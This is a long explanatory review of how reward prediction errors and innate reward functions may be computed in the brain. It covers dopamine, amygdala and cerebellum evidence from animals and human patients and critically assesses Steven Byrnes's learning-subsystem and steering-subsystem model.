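Vignali, Mutersbaugh and Hull (2024), from the same laboratory, found that climbing fibres also respond to cues that resemble the rewarded one but predict no reward. A prediction error should not do this once the mouse can tell the cues apart. The result would be consistent with a prediction error if the part of the brain that supplies the prediction treats similar cues as the same.

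To test whether mice learn from these signals, Jin and Hull put a light-sensitive protein called GtACR2 into neurons of the inferior olive. During training, they used light to inhibit these neurons whenever an unexpected reward arrived. The climbing-fibre response then transferred poorly to the cue, and the mice were worse at timing their licks in anticipation of the reward.

The first of these effects, the poor transfer, bears on where the error is calculated. It suggests that the climbing fibres' own response to reward helps to create their later response to the cue, which recordings alone had not shown. If another region, such as the dopamine system, did all the learning and sent the climbing fibres an error signal it had already calculated, silencing the olive at the time of the reward should not have stopped that region from learning about the cue. The fibres should then have responded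 to the cue as usual. Alternatively, silencing the olive may have changed the cerebellum's output to the dopamine neurons and so disturbed learning there.

The effect on licking is narrower than the effects of silencing climbing fibres in eyeblink conditioning. Jin and Hull report impaired timing of anticipatory licks, so the mice may still have learned from other signals that a reward was coming. If so, the cerebellum would use reward signals to time movements. This would make it a supervised learner of timing, closer to the scheme of Hoang and colleagues than to a general critic.

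PsyPost's *Neuroscientists uncover new insights into the cerebellum's role in learning* describes evidence from monkeys that the cerebellum does more than improve timing. The monkeys learned, with juice as the reward, which hand movement to make for each of several symbols, normally in 50 to 70 tries. When a drug silenced the posterior lateral cerebellum, they had difficulty learning new pairs, but they performed familiar pairs and moved their hands as well as before, so clumsiness cannot explain the deficit. Because the drug silenced the whole region, the monkeys may have lost a reward error signal, a supervised error signal, or the ability to keep the symbol in mind until the juice came.

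## Evidence from people: patients, surgical recordings and brain imaging

Researchers cannot put electrodes into a healthy person's brain just for an experiment. They can ask patients to play a short game while a surgeon already has an electrode in place, study people in whom disease has damaged the amygdala or cerebellum, or use a brain scanner. The surgical studies are small. *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings* (Tong, 2026) reviews 15 studies of reward that used electrodes inside the brain. They averaged about 12 patients, and one had a single patient.

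### Dopamine during brain surgery

In *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards*, Zaghloul and colleagues (2009) recorded from the substantia nigra of ten people with Parkinson's disease while surgeons implanted electrodes nearby to relieve their symptoms. For about five minutes, the patients drew cards from a red or a blue deck on a screen. One deck won 65 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent. After a win, they saw a picture of gold coins and heard a cash register ring, but they received no real money. By the end, the patients chose the better deck on 70 per cent of draws, up from about half at the start.

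The researchers estimated what each patient expected from each deck, giving most weight to recent draws. They classed a win as unexpected if the estimate was below 0.5, and a loss as unexpected if it was above 0.5. Between 150 and 375 milliseconds after the result, 14 of 15 cells that looked like dopamine neurons fired more for unexpected wins than for unexpected losses, mainly because firing rose after wins. Firing showed no detectable difference between expected wins and expected losses.

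This resembles the pattern in monkeys, but even a likely outcome should produce some prediction error. For a patient who has learned the odds, an expected win produces an error of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 and an expected loss 0 − 0.35 = −0.35, a difference of 0.7. For unexpected outcomes the errors are 0.65 and −0.65, a difference of 1.3. The difference in firing between expected wins and losses should therefore have been about half that between unexpected wins and losses. Firing did tend to increase with the size of the error, but not reliably. With only 15 cells, the researchers could easily have missed a weak graded signal.

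The cells also did not respond to the decks, whereas a monkey's dopamine neurons respond to a light that predicts juice. This is less of a problem for the theory, because the same two decks appeared straight after every result. The patient learned nothing new from seeing them, so the error at that moment should have been close to zero.

A greater worry is that Zaghloul and colleagues selected the 15 cells from 67 partly by how they responded to feedback. This could have exaggerated the difference between wins and losses, although it is less likely to have created the effect of expectation. The patients also had Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, and the surviving neurons may not be typical.

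Recordings like these cannot show that the patients learned from the signal. Ramayya, Pedisich and colleagues (2017), in *Proximity of Substantia Nigra Microstimulation to Putative GABAergic Neurons*, passed a small current through the substantia nigra while patients learned which of two options was more rewarding. The current's effect on their learning depended on how close the electrode was to cells that appeared to be inhibitory. The experiment is good evidence that the substantia nigra affects human learning, but it does not isolate the role of the dopamine neurons.

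### Measuring the chemical itself

Other teams have measured dopamine instead of spikes. They lower a carbon fibre into the brain, change its voltage rapidly and record the resulting current. A statistical model, trained on laboratory solutions of known concentration, uses the current to estimate the dopamine level ten times a second.

Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, used this method in 17 people with Parkinson's disease. The patients repeatedly decided how much of a portfolio to invest in a market that then rose or fell. Dopamine in the striatum followed a mixture of the ordinary reward prediction error and a counterfactual error, which measures how much better or worse the result could have been.

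Suppose someone with $100 invests half of it, expects to gain $2, and sees the market rise by 10 per cent. The gain is $5, so the ordinary error is +3. Investing everything would have gained $10, so the investor also missed out on $5. If the brain subtracts the missed gain, the total is −2, and dopamine could fall after a win. Kishida and colleagues didn't know how the brain combines the two errors. They also didn't know whether the mixture occurs only in people, because nobody had looked for it in animals.

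Parkinson's disease could have distorted these measurements. To avoid this problem, Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, studied three people with essential tremor, a disorder that probably leaves the dopamine system intact. The patients played for real money. Some choices paid either a dollar or nothing, and others cost either a dollar or nothing.

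Across all trials, dopamine in the caudate nucleus did not differ between positive and negative TD errors. It did differ within 300 milliseconds on trials with a possible win, but not on trials with a possible loss. The researchers then tried a model that learns about rewards and punishments separately. It fitted the choices of both the patients and 42 healthy volunteers better than the standard model. When the researchers sorted the loss trials by the new model's errors, dopamine was lower after worse-than-expected punishments than after better-than-expected ones, but only between 400 and 600 milliseconds after the event.

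The idea of separate systems has some support from a study of 20 people with epilepsy, included in Tong's review, in which signals for reward and punishment appeared in different parts of the cortex. But the dopamine result comes from 1,164 prediction errors in only three people. The statistical tests treat the errors as the sample, so they show that the pattern is fairly reliable in these three patients, not that most people have it.

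In these experiments, the expectation comes from a model of how the patient learns. Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, used a simpler measure of expectation, the previous offer in a bargaining game. Four people with Parkinson's disease each played during two operations. Another player proposed how to split $20, and if the patient refused, neither got anything. Dopamine rose when an offer was better than the last one and fell when it was worse, while serotonin followed the size of the current offer.

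Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this dopamine signal corresponds to a learning rate of 1, which means that each prediction equals the latest outcome. However, the previous offer had no reliable effect on whether a patient accepted the current one, so it is unclear whether the patients used the signal. The patients accepted half the offers they thought came from people and three-quarters of those from a computer. Their overall dopamine level was higher when they thought they were playing with people. In *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026) reported that probable dopamine neurons track whether an offer is better or worse than the norm the patient has come to expect.

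*Dopamine release in human associative striatum during reversal learning* combined two methods that don't require surgery, fMRI and a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for its receptors. Participants released dopamine in the striatum when the odds in a card game reversed, and the amount was related to the absolute size of their prediction errors. This looks more like unsigned surprise than a signed reward prediction error, but the tracer responds too slowly to separate a brief burst of dopamine from the dip that follows.

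The other method, which is much faster, measures dopamine in the lining of the nose. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) used it in healthy people in a preprint, *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*. As people learned, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue, whether the reward was a drink or money. When the researchers changed the size or timing of the money without warning, the pattern soon adjusted. This is the closest human match to the shift in the monkey recordings, but the nasal signal may not have the same source as dopamine in the striatum.

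### Neurons in the human amygdala

Surgeons sometimes leave electrodes in the amygdala of people with severe epilepsy for several days to find where their seizures begin. This gives researchers more time for experiments than an operation does. *Observational learning computations in neurons of the human anterior cingulate cortex* describes an experiment in which patients learned from their own results and from watching other players.

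Neurons in the amygdala and in two frontal areas responded to whether the patient had won and how much. Some amygdala neurons also responded to how much another player had won. If one of these neurons fired more when the patient won a large amount, it usually fired more when the other player did too. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the two responses tended to go in opposite directions.

The prediction error for other people's results appeared in the anterior cingulate. While the patient watched, some cells there first signalled the expected value of the other player's choice, and then the amount won minus that expectation. The researchers tested the effects of the amount and the expectation separately and found that the cells were not responding to the amount alone. These cells did not signal prediction errors for the patient's own results. In people as in monkeys, the amygdala seems to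 register what an outcome is worth, whoever receives it, but this experiment gives no evidence that it calculates the error.

A value signal should also influence choices. Reitich-Stolero, Aberg and colleagues (2025), in *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, recorded neurons while people learned which options tended to win money and which tended to lose it. Neurons in the amygdala and the temporal cortex changed their firing rate before a person decided to explore, which means trying something other than the option that has seemed best so far. This happened both when people were trying to win money and when they were trying to avoid losing it.

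People explored more when they were trying to avoid losses, and their amygdala neurons also fired more noisily. The noise could increase exploration by sometimes making the worse option look better. If two options have learned values of −0.3 and −0.5, small random disturbances will rarely change which one looks better, but if the disturbances often exceed 0.2, the person will sometimes try the worse option.

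This may also help explain why monkeys with amygdala damage choose less consistently, since losing a value signal, like adding noise to it, would make choices less reliable. But the word "drive" in the paper's title implies causation, which recordings alone can't establish. The prospect of a loss could make people tense, and tension could increase both the noise and the exploration. To test for causation, researchers would have to change activity in the amygdala and see whether exploration changes.

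### Living without an amygdala

Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In 2010 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues gave two people with such damage a series of gambles. Most people show loss aversion, which means that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. A simple model gives the value of an even gamble as:

value = 0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss

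λ (lambda) is the weight on losses relative to gains. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, because its value is 10 − 15 = −5. With a λ of 1, they would accept it, because its value is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The two patients showed almost no loss aversion, but according to *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion*, they still responded normally to the size of the reward. The amygdala therefore cannot be the only part of the human brain that computes a reward's value.

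Other evidence makes its role in losses less certain:

- *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* also cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in the striatum and frontal cortex reflected loss aversion, but activity in the amygdala did not.
- In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, the amygdala's response depended on the size of a possible loss only after the participants had seen an emotional face. The strength of this response did not predict how much a person's loss aversion changed.
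- *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* describes a game in which people risked losing what they had collected. Damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure important for memory, made people more willing to take the risk as the possible loss grew. Damage to the amygdala did not. There were only three patients in the main comparison, however.

Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two people with Urbach-Wiethe disease for the framing effect. Given $50, most people are more willing to gamble if the safe option is to "lose $30" than if it is to "keep $20", although both leave them with $20. Brain imaging had linked this bias to the amygdala. Both patients gambled more overall than other people, but they showed the bias just as strongly, so the imaging may have picked up activity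 that accompanies the bias without causing it.

Talmi and colleagues raise another possibility, that the disease is an imperfect test of what the amygdala does. The damage develops over many years, often from childhood, so other parts of the brain have time to take over some of the amygdala's work. An ability that survives in these patients might therefore still depend on the amygdala in other people.

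The best-known patient with this disease is a woman called S.M. *Understanding Emotions*, a review, describes loss of fear as her main symptom. She handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without reporting any fear, though she reports other emotions. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly showed her a coloured slide followed by a blast from a horn. She sweated in response to the horn, as other people do, but never began to sweat in response to the slide, even though she could say which colour came before the horn. A patient with damage to the hippocampus learned to sweat in response to the slide but could not remember the colour.

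S.M. can also feel terror. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other patients with amygdala damage to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. Evidently a loud noise or a lack of air can be unpleasant without the amygdala. S.M. has trouble with events that are alarming because of what they predict, which suggests that the amygdala normally learns or recognises those predictions, while other structures supply the innate negative reward. Only three people were tested, but one clear case is enough to show that fear is possible without an amygdala.

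### Cerebellar patients and learning from reward

Nicholas, Amlang and colleagues, in *The role of the cerebellum in learning to predict reward*, studied 19 people with cerebellar ataxia, a loss of coordination caused by disease of the cerebellum, and 57 healthy people matched for age and sex. In one task, participants could do well only by learning gradually from feedback. In another, they could also use episodic memory, the memory of particular events. For example, someone who remembers that a picture paid 80 cents can choose it again without keeping a running average.

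The people with ataxia learned very poorly from trial and error in both tasks, but they could still use episodic memory to predict reward. This rules out explanations such as misunderstanding the task or not caring about the money, which should have impaired their use of memory as well.

*Beyond Motor Noise* considers whether clumsiness could explain such results. If a patient aims correctly but misses the target because of an unsteady hand, they get no reward and will wrongly learn that the aim was bad. This could ruin learning in a reaching task, but it is a poor explanation for bad choices between pictures. The article also cites an earlier study in which cerebellar patients learned abnormally from reward even though the task required only very simple movements.

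Undetected damage outside the cerebellum is harder to rule out. Ataxia often results from degenerative disease, and some of these diseases, such as multiple system atrophy, can also kill neurons in the basal ganglia. Damage to the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, would be expected to impair gradual learning from reward but spare episodic memory, as Nicholas and colleagues found.

Huvermann (2025), in *Cerebellar Contributions to Prediction Error Processing in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this problem by studying people who had had a stroke in the cerebellum, where the damage has clearer limits, and healthy young adults whose cerebellum she disturbed with single magnetic pulses through the skull. Scalp electrodes recorded the feedback-related negativity, a brief voltage change after feedback that normally varies with the size and sign of the prediction error.

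In both groups, this signal reflected the prediction error less strongly than normal. The healthy volunteers had no disease that could have spread to other regions, so their result is good evidence that the cerebellum contributes to error signals in the cerebral cortex. Magnetic pulses also weakened a signal that appears as soon as a person makes a mistake, before any feedback. In a separate task without reward learning, the pulses had this effect only when they came close in time to the signal, so general distraction is an unlikely cause.

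Yet neither the stroke patients nor the volunteers learned less successfully overall. Huvermann suggests that other brain areas compensated. The scalp signal may also accompany learning without being essential to it. By contrast, *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors* (Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues, 2025) reports problems with both learning and the error signal in people with cerebellar degeneration. A stroke usually spares much of the cerebellum, while degeneration often affects both sides, so the amount of healthy tissue left may explain why the results differ. Testing people whose degeneration is confined to the cerebellum would show whether damage elsewhere contributes to these problems.

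### Reward errors in cerebellar scans

Many imaging studies have found activity in the cerebellum when people expect to win money. *The Role of the Human Cerebellum for Learning*, a systematic review, describes an analysis that pooled 31 of these studies and found such activity in several regions, including lobule VI and left Crus I. But in these tasks people earn the money by pressing a button quickly, so some of the activity could come from preparing to press.

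In *Neural correlates of reinforcement learning in the human cerebellum*, Trach and McDougle (2025) scanned 32 people as they repeatedly chose between two images. They randomly changed which button went with which image, so a reward for choosing an image was not a reward for any particular movement. Activity in Crus I and Crus II still followed the prediction error from trial to trial.

The cerebellum also responded more when feedback came 0.8 seconds after the choice than when it came after 3 seconds. Motor learning in the cerebellum similarly depends on short delays, since a climbing fibre has to fire soon after the parallel fibres whose synapses it changes. If learning from reward does too, the cerebellum could help people learn from immediate results, but other structures would have to handle late ones. However, the scans cannot show that climbing fibres carried the signal, because fMRI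 does not separate their activity from that of the granule cells.

The signal is not specific to reward either. *Unsupervised nonmotor learning in the human cerebellum*, a preprint by Trach, Ou and colleagues (2026), describes people who watched a series of images, some of which tended to follow others. They made no choices, received no rewards and reported no knowledge of the pattern. Parts of the cerebellum still signalled prediction errors when an unlikely image appeared.

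*The cerebellum is involved in processing of predictions and prediction errors* reports strong activity in Crus I and lobule VI when an expected unpleasant event did not occur. The activity disappeared once people no longer expected the event. The paper also cites a language study in which Crus I and Crus II responded when a sentence such as "two plus two is" ended in "apple".

The scans are consistent with a cerebellum that predicts many kinds of events, including rewards. It could help with learning from reward by predicting when a reward will come, as the work on the timing of licking in mice suggests. Researchers could test whether it also has a separate signal for reward by scanning the same people during equally surprising events with and without money at stake.

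### The human tectum

There is little evidence about reward in the human superior colliculus. The studies in Tong's review cover 17 brain regions but not the colliculus, and surgeons seldom have a medical reason to put electrodes there. Damage confined to the colliculus is also rare, so there is no equivalent patient to S.M., who has amygdala damage.

The tectum is also difficult to scan. Smoothing the images blurs it into its neighbours, including the periaqueductal grey just beneath it, and heartbeat and breathing disturb the signal from the midbrain. Limbrick-Oldfield, Leech and colleagues (2018) faced these problems in the nearby dopamine regions in *Financial gain- and loss-related BOLD signals in the human ventral tegmental area*. They took finer images, developed a new way of aligning different people's brains and modelled the disturbances from heartbeat and breathing. They then detected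 responses to both gains and losses.

Imaging can show differences within a single midbrain structure. In *Anatomical and functional organization of the human substantia nigra and its connections*, Zhang, Larcher and colleagues (2017) found that the part of the substantia nigra nearest the midline responded more to wins than to losses, as a value signal should. Two other parts responded equally to both, which suggests that they signal salience.

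The same comparison of gains and losses could help separate value from priority in the colliculus. But researchers would have to keep participants' eyes still, because people tend to look at whatever might bring them money.

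## Cell types and wiring: where innate reward may come from

A brain can calculate prediction errors only if something supplies the reward, r, by marking sugar as good and pain as bad. Campbell and colleagues traced the value terms of the TD error to the striatum but did not establish where r comes from. Recent maps of the brain's cells give a clue to where the innate part of the reward function is.

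### Where the cell types are

To make a cell atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, group similar cells into types and map where each type occurs. Several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain in 2023. They found the greatest variety of cell types in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, a group of structures that includes part of the basal ganglia. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain the most types, since it supports the most complex thought.

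Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint, offer an explanation. They argue that the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum grow by adding copies of the same few circuits, while the hypothalamus, pallidum and brainstem grow by adding new kinds of cell. They describe both patterns as power laws, which have the form:

T = c × N^b

The number of cell types in a region, T, is related to its number of neurons, N, by T = cN^b, where c is a constant. The exponent b is below 1 in the first group of regions and above 1 in the second. With illustrative exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types in the first group and about 16 times as many in the second.

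Chen and Macosko think the first group runs general-purpose learning algorithms, which need more capacity but not more kinds of parts. They think the second group holds special-purpose rules that evolution had to add one at a time. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. They include the reward function among these rules, as a long list of innate drives and aversions.

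The counts show where the variety is, but not what it is for. A swallowing circuit needs specialised cells even if it teaches the animal nothing, so much of the variety may serve reflexes and bodily upkeep instead of reward. The retina has dozens of cell types and supplies no reward. The thalamus is also diverse, yet Chen and Macosko leave it out of their proposed reward function. Repetition also doesn't prove that the cortex starts without innate knowledge, because genes could specify the connections between cells of the same type.

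Stimulation gives more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

### A need for company

Some innate drives are social, such as the need for company, which Adam Marblestone describes in Asterisk. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control this need. Isolation puts a mouse in an unpleasant state, which the researchers compare to loneliness. The mouse then seeks out other mice and interacts with them more when it finds them.

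This need works much like thirst, in that the same encounter matters more to a mouse that has been alone. A reward function could reproduce this by multiplying the amount of contact by a need that rises in isolation and falls in company. But the finding fits both the relief and incentive views of drives. If relief alone is the reward, a lonely mouse should learn to press a lever that silences the circuit, even if no other mouse appears.

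Experience can also change a drive. In rats, repeated salt deprivation raises the normal appetite for salt through a change in the hypothalamus. In mice, a hypothalamic circuit makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares such changes to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number but doesn't build a model of the world.

### Why genes cannot point to a concept

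This distinction is central to Byrnes's model of the brain, which he revised in January 2026. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and the amygdala, which he treats as part cortex and part striatum. Genes still provide its learning rules, broad wiring plan and settings such as learning rates. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

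Chen and Macosko use the same division, but they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their preprint is not independent support for it.

Suppose it would help a mouse to flee from an expanding dark shape overhead. Some neurons in its visual cortex may come to represent such shapes, but if Byrnes is right, which ones depends on chance and experience. The genome lays down the wiring before these neurons acquire their meaning, so it cannot connect the right ones to the escape circuit. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs crude senses of its own. Even those senses could not detect debt or a colleague's respect, which people also care about.

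The argument depends on whether the cortex and the other structures learn from scratch. One of Byrnes's reasons for thinking they do is the number of granule cells in the human cerebellum, about 50 billion. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, which is less than a sixth of a bit per granule cell. Choosing between even two possible inputs takes one bit, so the genome cannot specify each cell's connections individually. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the granule cells' output has to learn what it means. But a short genetic rule could also produce a regular pattern, as a short program can draw a large grid. This reason also doesn't apply to structures without this kind of wiring, and Byrnes doesn't list the amygdala among those that have it.

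Many researchers would reject the premise. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Others compare the cortex to a pretrained artificial network, with evolution as the training. Byrnes replies that discussions of what is innate often treat the brain as a whole, and that an animal can have plenty of innate behaviour even if none of it comes from the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth.

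A reader of Byrnes's series raised the case of newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks' gestation. This seemed too complicated for a brainstem reflex. Byrnes pointed to a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally, and suggested that newborn opossums might find the teat just by following a smell and turning at random when blocked. As he acknowledged, the cortex is only part of what he calls the learning subsystem, so the study doesn't settle whether the behavior requires learning.

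The same reader suggested that a learning circuit could start with a few useful connections. Byrnes doubted that the brain does this but thought it would make little difference to the theory. Such connections would matter somewhat to the argument about genes, however, because they could link a few cortical neurons to an innate reaction.

Another reader asked whether curiosity might arise from the organisation of the cortex instead of from the brainstem. Byrnes accepted that when a cortical signal affects reward through a connection to the brainstem, it is "a little bit arbitrary" whether to attribute the effect to the cortex or the brainstem. So the border between his subsystems is partly a matter of definition.

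### Learning to predict an innate reaction

Byrnes proposes that a circuit he calls a short-term predictor links concepts to innate reactions. It is a supervised learner with three kinds of connection. The context is any information that might be useful, the output is the circuit's prediction, and the supervisor is a signal that arrives slightly later and shows what the output should have been. The table gives four examples from his work and from experiments that his model could explain.

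| What the circuit learns | Context | Output | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| To flinch at a shout of "Fore!" on a golf course | Sights and sounds | Command to flinch | Signal that something has hit the face |
| To sweat at a slide that precedes a loud horn | The slide's colour | Command to sweat | Innate sweating at the horn |
| To judge whether a plan is good | Thoughts and sensations | Estimate of value | Innate pleasure or displeasure at the result |
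| To excite dopamine neurons sooner | Signals about a light | Early signal to dopamine neurons | The amygdala's later signal |

In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, a post from 2020, Byrnes describes a simple way for such a circuit to learn. It compares how often each context signal occurs just before the supervisor with how often it occurs in general. Suppose that a shout came just before 8 of the last 10 blows to the face, while shouts occur in 1 per cent of all moments. The ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80, so the circuit connects the shout to the flinch. The sight of grass came before all ten blows, but if the golfer sees grass all the time, the ratio is 1 and grass has no effect. (ANCCR makes a similar comparison when it looks back from a reward to its possible causes.)

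A short-term predictor looks ahead by only a fraction of a second. To predict further ahead, Byrnes adds a loop through the steering subsystem. When the steering subsystem has direct evidence, such as food in the mouth, it sends the correct answer as the supervisor. When it has none, it sends the predictor's own latest output back. The predictor is then learning from its next guess, much as in TD learning:

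target = R, if the steering subsystem has direct evidence

target = V(next), if it does not

The usual TD target, r + γV(next), adds the two terms, whereas Byrnes's version chooses between them. The difference matters when rewards or punishments last. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 for every second it hurts and γ is 1, the usual rule assigns a value of −20 to an injury that hurts for 20 seconds and −40 to one that hurts for 40. In Byrnes's version, both have a value of −1, because the target is only the next known outcome. He prefers this version partly because people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad, though he suspects that the brain follows neither rule exactly. Recordings could help decide between the two rules, because a cue for two drops of juice in succession should have about twice the value of a cue for one drop under the usual rule, but about the same value under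 his.

Byrnes calls the predictors in these loops thought assessors. One estimates how good a thought is overall and serves as the critic. Others predict particular reactions, such as goosebumps, tears or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Marblestone's account in Asterisk gives the example of laughter, which Byrnes thinks an innate circuit triggers in babies when it detects slight signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. A thought assessor learns which patterns in the cortex come before laughter. Years later, a joke can activate similar patterns, and the assessor signals that laughter is appropriate. The steering subsystem can then respond without any representation of the joke.

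The closest known parallel is in fruit flies. According to Marblestone, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. There is less evidence from mammals. Byrnes used to cite the varied dopamine responses that Engelhard and colleagues recorded in mice, but withdrew this point after Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the responses had another explanation. Marblestone himself says that the model is not fully worked out and that testing it would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

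### The colliculus as an innate sensor

In Byrnes's model, the superior colliculus is the steering subsystem's own visual system. According to Asterisk, it detects motion, faces and threats by innate rules before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The looming experiments in mice support this for threats. In adult monkeys, however, Katz, Yu and colleagues found that the colliculus's responses to faces and looming patterns vanished when they silenced the relay to the visual cortex. The monkey colliculus therefore seems to get its visual information through the visual cortex, which Byrnes says genes cannot use as a detector.

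The model could still be right in two ways. The direct fibres from the retina may matter more in newborns, when an innate detector would be most useful. Or genes may be able to use the primary visual cortex after all. Its map of the visual field has much the same layout in every monkey, so genes could guide its fibres to the matching points in the colliculus even if experience sets the finer details. But this second possibility would weaken the case for a separate visual system.

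Byrnes accepts that the colliculus can change with experience. If an animal wears prism glasses, which shift everything it sees, the colliculus gradually realigns its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements. He guesses that this realignment might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. But Griggs and colleagues found that collicular neurons distinguished which of 72 arbitrary shapes had brought a monkey more juice, and eight numbers could not record that. They think the values come from the tail of the caudate nucleus, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. If they are right, the finding fits his model.

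Zhang and colleagues found dopamine-dependent learning in the deep layers of the colliculus, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the colliculus lies outside the learning subsystem. However, a stronger response to one flash might need only one adjustable connection. If mice could learn the values of dozens of images, and blocking dopamine in the colliculus prevented this, the colliculus would look much more like part of the learning subsystem.

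### The amygdala as a set of predictors

Byrnes expects the central nucleus of the amygdala to contain dozens of small groups of neurons. Genes would determine which innate reaction each group controls and which teaching signal it receives, while experience would determine what sets it off. For example, the group for goosebumps would be in the same place in everyone but respond to music in one person and to spiders in another. In 2023, Lischinsky and colleagues reported that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in different situations and connect to different targets. This is what Byrnes's model predicts, but two groups are far fewer than dozens.

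The best evidence for this role comes from S.M., the patient without an amygdala, who sweated when the horn sounded but not when she saw the slide that predicted it. In Byrnes's terms, she still had the context and the supervisor but had lost the predictor between them. Her panic when she breathed carbon dioxide also fits this account, because the steering subsystem can detect suffocation without a learned prediction.

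Recordings from monkeys show that amygdala neurons signal the amount and probability of juice, the risk of a gamble, the monkey's plans and another monkey's likely choice. A predictor of sweating or freezing would need few of these signals. Byrnes could reply that many of the recordings come from the basolateral part, and that he assigns some of the amygdala to the cortex, where neurons could represent almost anything. But this makes the model hard to refute, since a finding that doesn't fit one part can be assigned to the other.

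Holland and Gallagher's rats are a better test because their damage was in the central nucleus. This damage stopped surprise from speeding up learning. Losing a set of predictors should impair the reactions they control, but there is no obvious reason why it should also have this effect. Byrnes's model includes a way to change learning rates from moment to moment, but he attributes it to cells in the striatum. The central nucleus therefore seems to have at least one function that he does not assign to it.

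### The cerebellum as a way to save time

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum monitors signals elsewhere in the nervous system and learns to send the same signals sooner. This would be useful because signals take time to travel along nerves and through the cortex's many processing steps. He estimates that the cerebellum has 300,000 of these predictors by dividing its 15 million Purkinje cells into groups of 50 that share a teaching signal. The group size comes from mice, so the human number could be quite different.

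Miall and colleagues proposed a similar theory in 1993, based on an engineering method for controlling machines whose feedback arrives late. Critics objected that the teaching signal would arrive after the synapses it was supposed to change had been active. A synapse can keep a trace of its recent activity, but the critics thought the trace lasted at most about 200 milliseconds. Byrnes replies that this is long enough for a signal to arrive from the toes, and that later experiments suggest the limit is not strict. A reader also objected that sending a signal early may change the signal the circuit is meant to predict. Byrnes assumes that each predictor looks ahead by less time than its output takes to return, but he calls his ideas about how it might find the right interval "idle speculation".

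Several findings fit the theory. In eyeblink conditioning, the cerebellum learns to produce a blink shortly before the puff of air that would have triggered one. Kostadinov and colleagues found that neighbouring strips of the cerebellum receive different signals about the same reward, as they might if they were separate predictors. When Jin and Hull silenced the climbing fibres' response to reward, mice became worse at timing their licks.

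Other results suggest that the cerebellum does more than save time. People with cerebellar ataxia learned poorly from trial and error, although losing a system that only saves fractions of a second should make choices slower, not worse. Monkeys with part of the cerebellum silenced struggled to learn new pairs of symbols and hand movements, but did not struggle to perform familiar ones. This is even harder to explain if the cerebellum copies what other areas have already learned, because it would have had time to copy only the familiar pairs, so silencing it should have impaired those instead. Byrnes could reply that some learning depends on signals arriving quickly. He also says that the rest of his model would still hold if he were wrong about the cerebellum, since people can live independently without one.

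Byrnes applies the theory most boldly to the speed of dopamine neurons, which can respond to a light before the amygdala usually does. In a short 2021 post, *How is low-latency phasic dopamine so fast?*, he notes that Redgrave once attributed this fast response to the colliculus but later helped show that it survives when the colliculus is silenced. Byrnes proposes that the amygdala first learns to excite dopamine neurons when the light appears, and that the cerebellum then learns to send the same signal sooner.

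Carta and colleagues found excitatory fibres from the cerebellum to the ventral tegmental area, so a suitable route exists. But Byrnes dismissed the colliculus too quickly. The experiment he cites shows only that monkeys with an intact visual cortex can manage without the colliculus. In Zhang and colleagues' mice, a drug in the colliculus removed most of the dopamine response to the light, which would be surprising if the signal came from a cerebellum that had learned to imitate the amygdala. The cerebellum also needs a source of information about the light. When Takakuwa and colleagues silenced the colliculus in monkeys without a primary visual cortex, the dopamine response almost disappeared, so the cerebellum could not have produced it alone.

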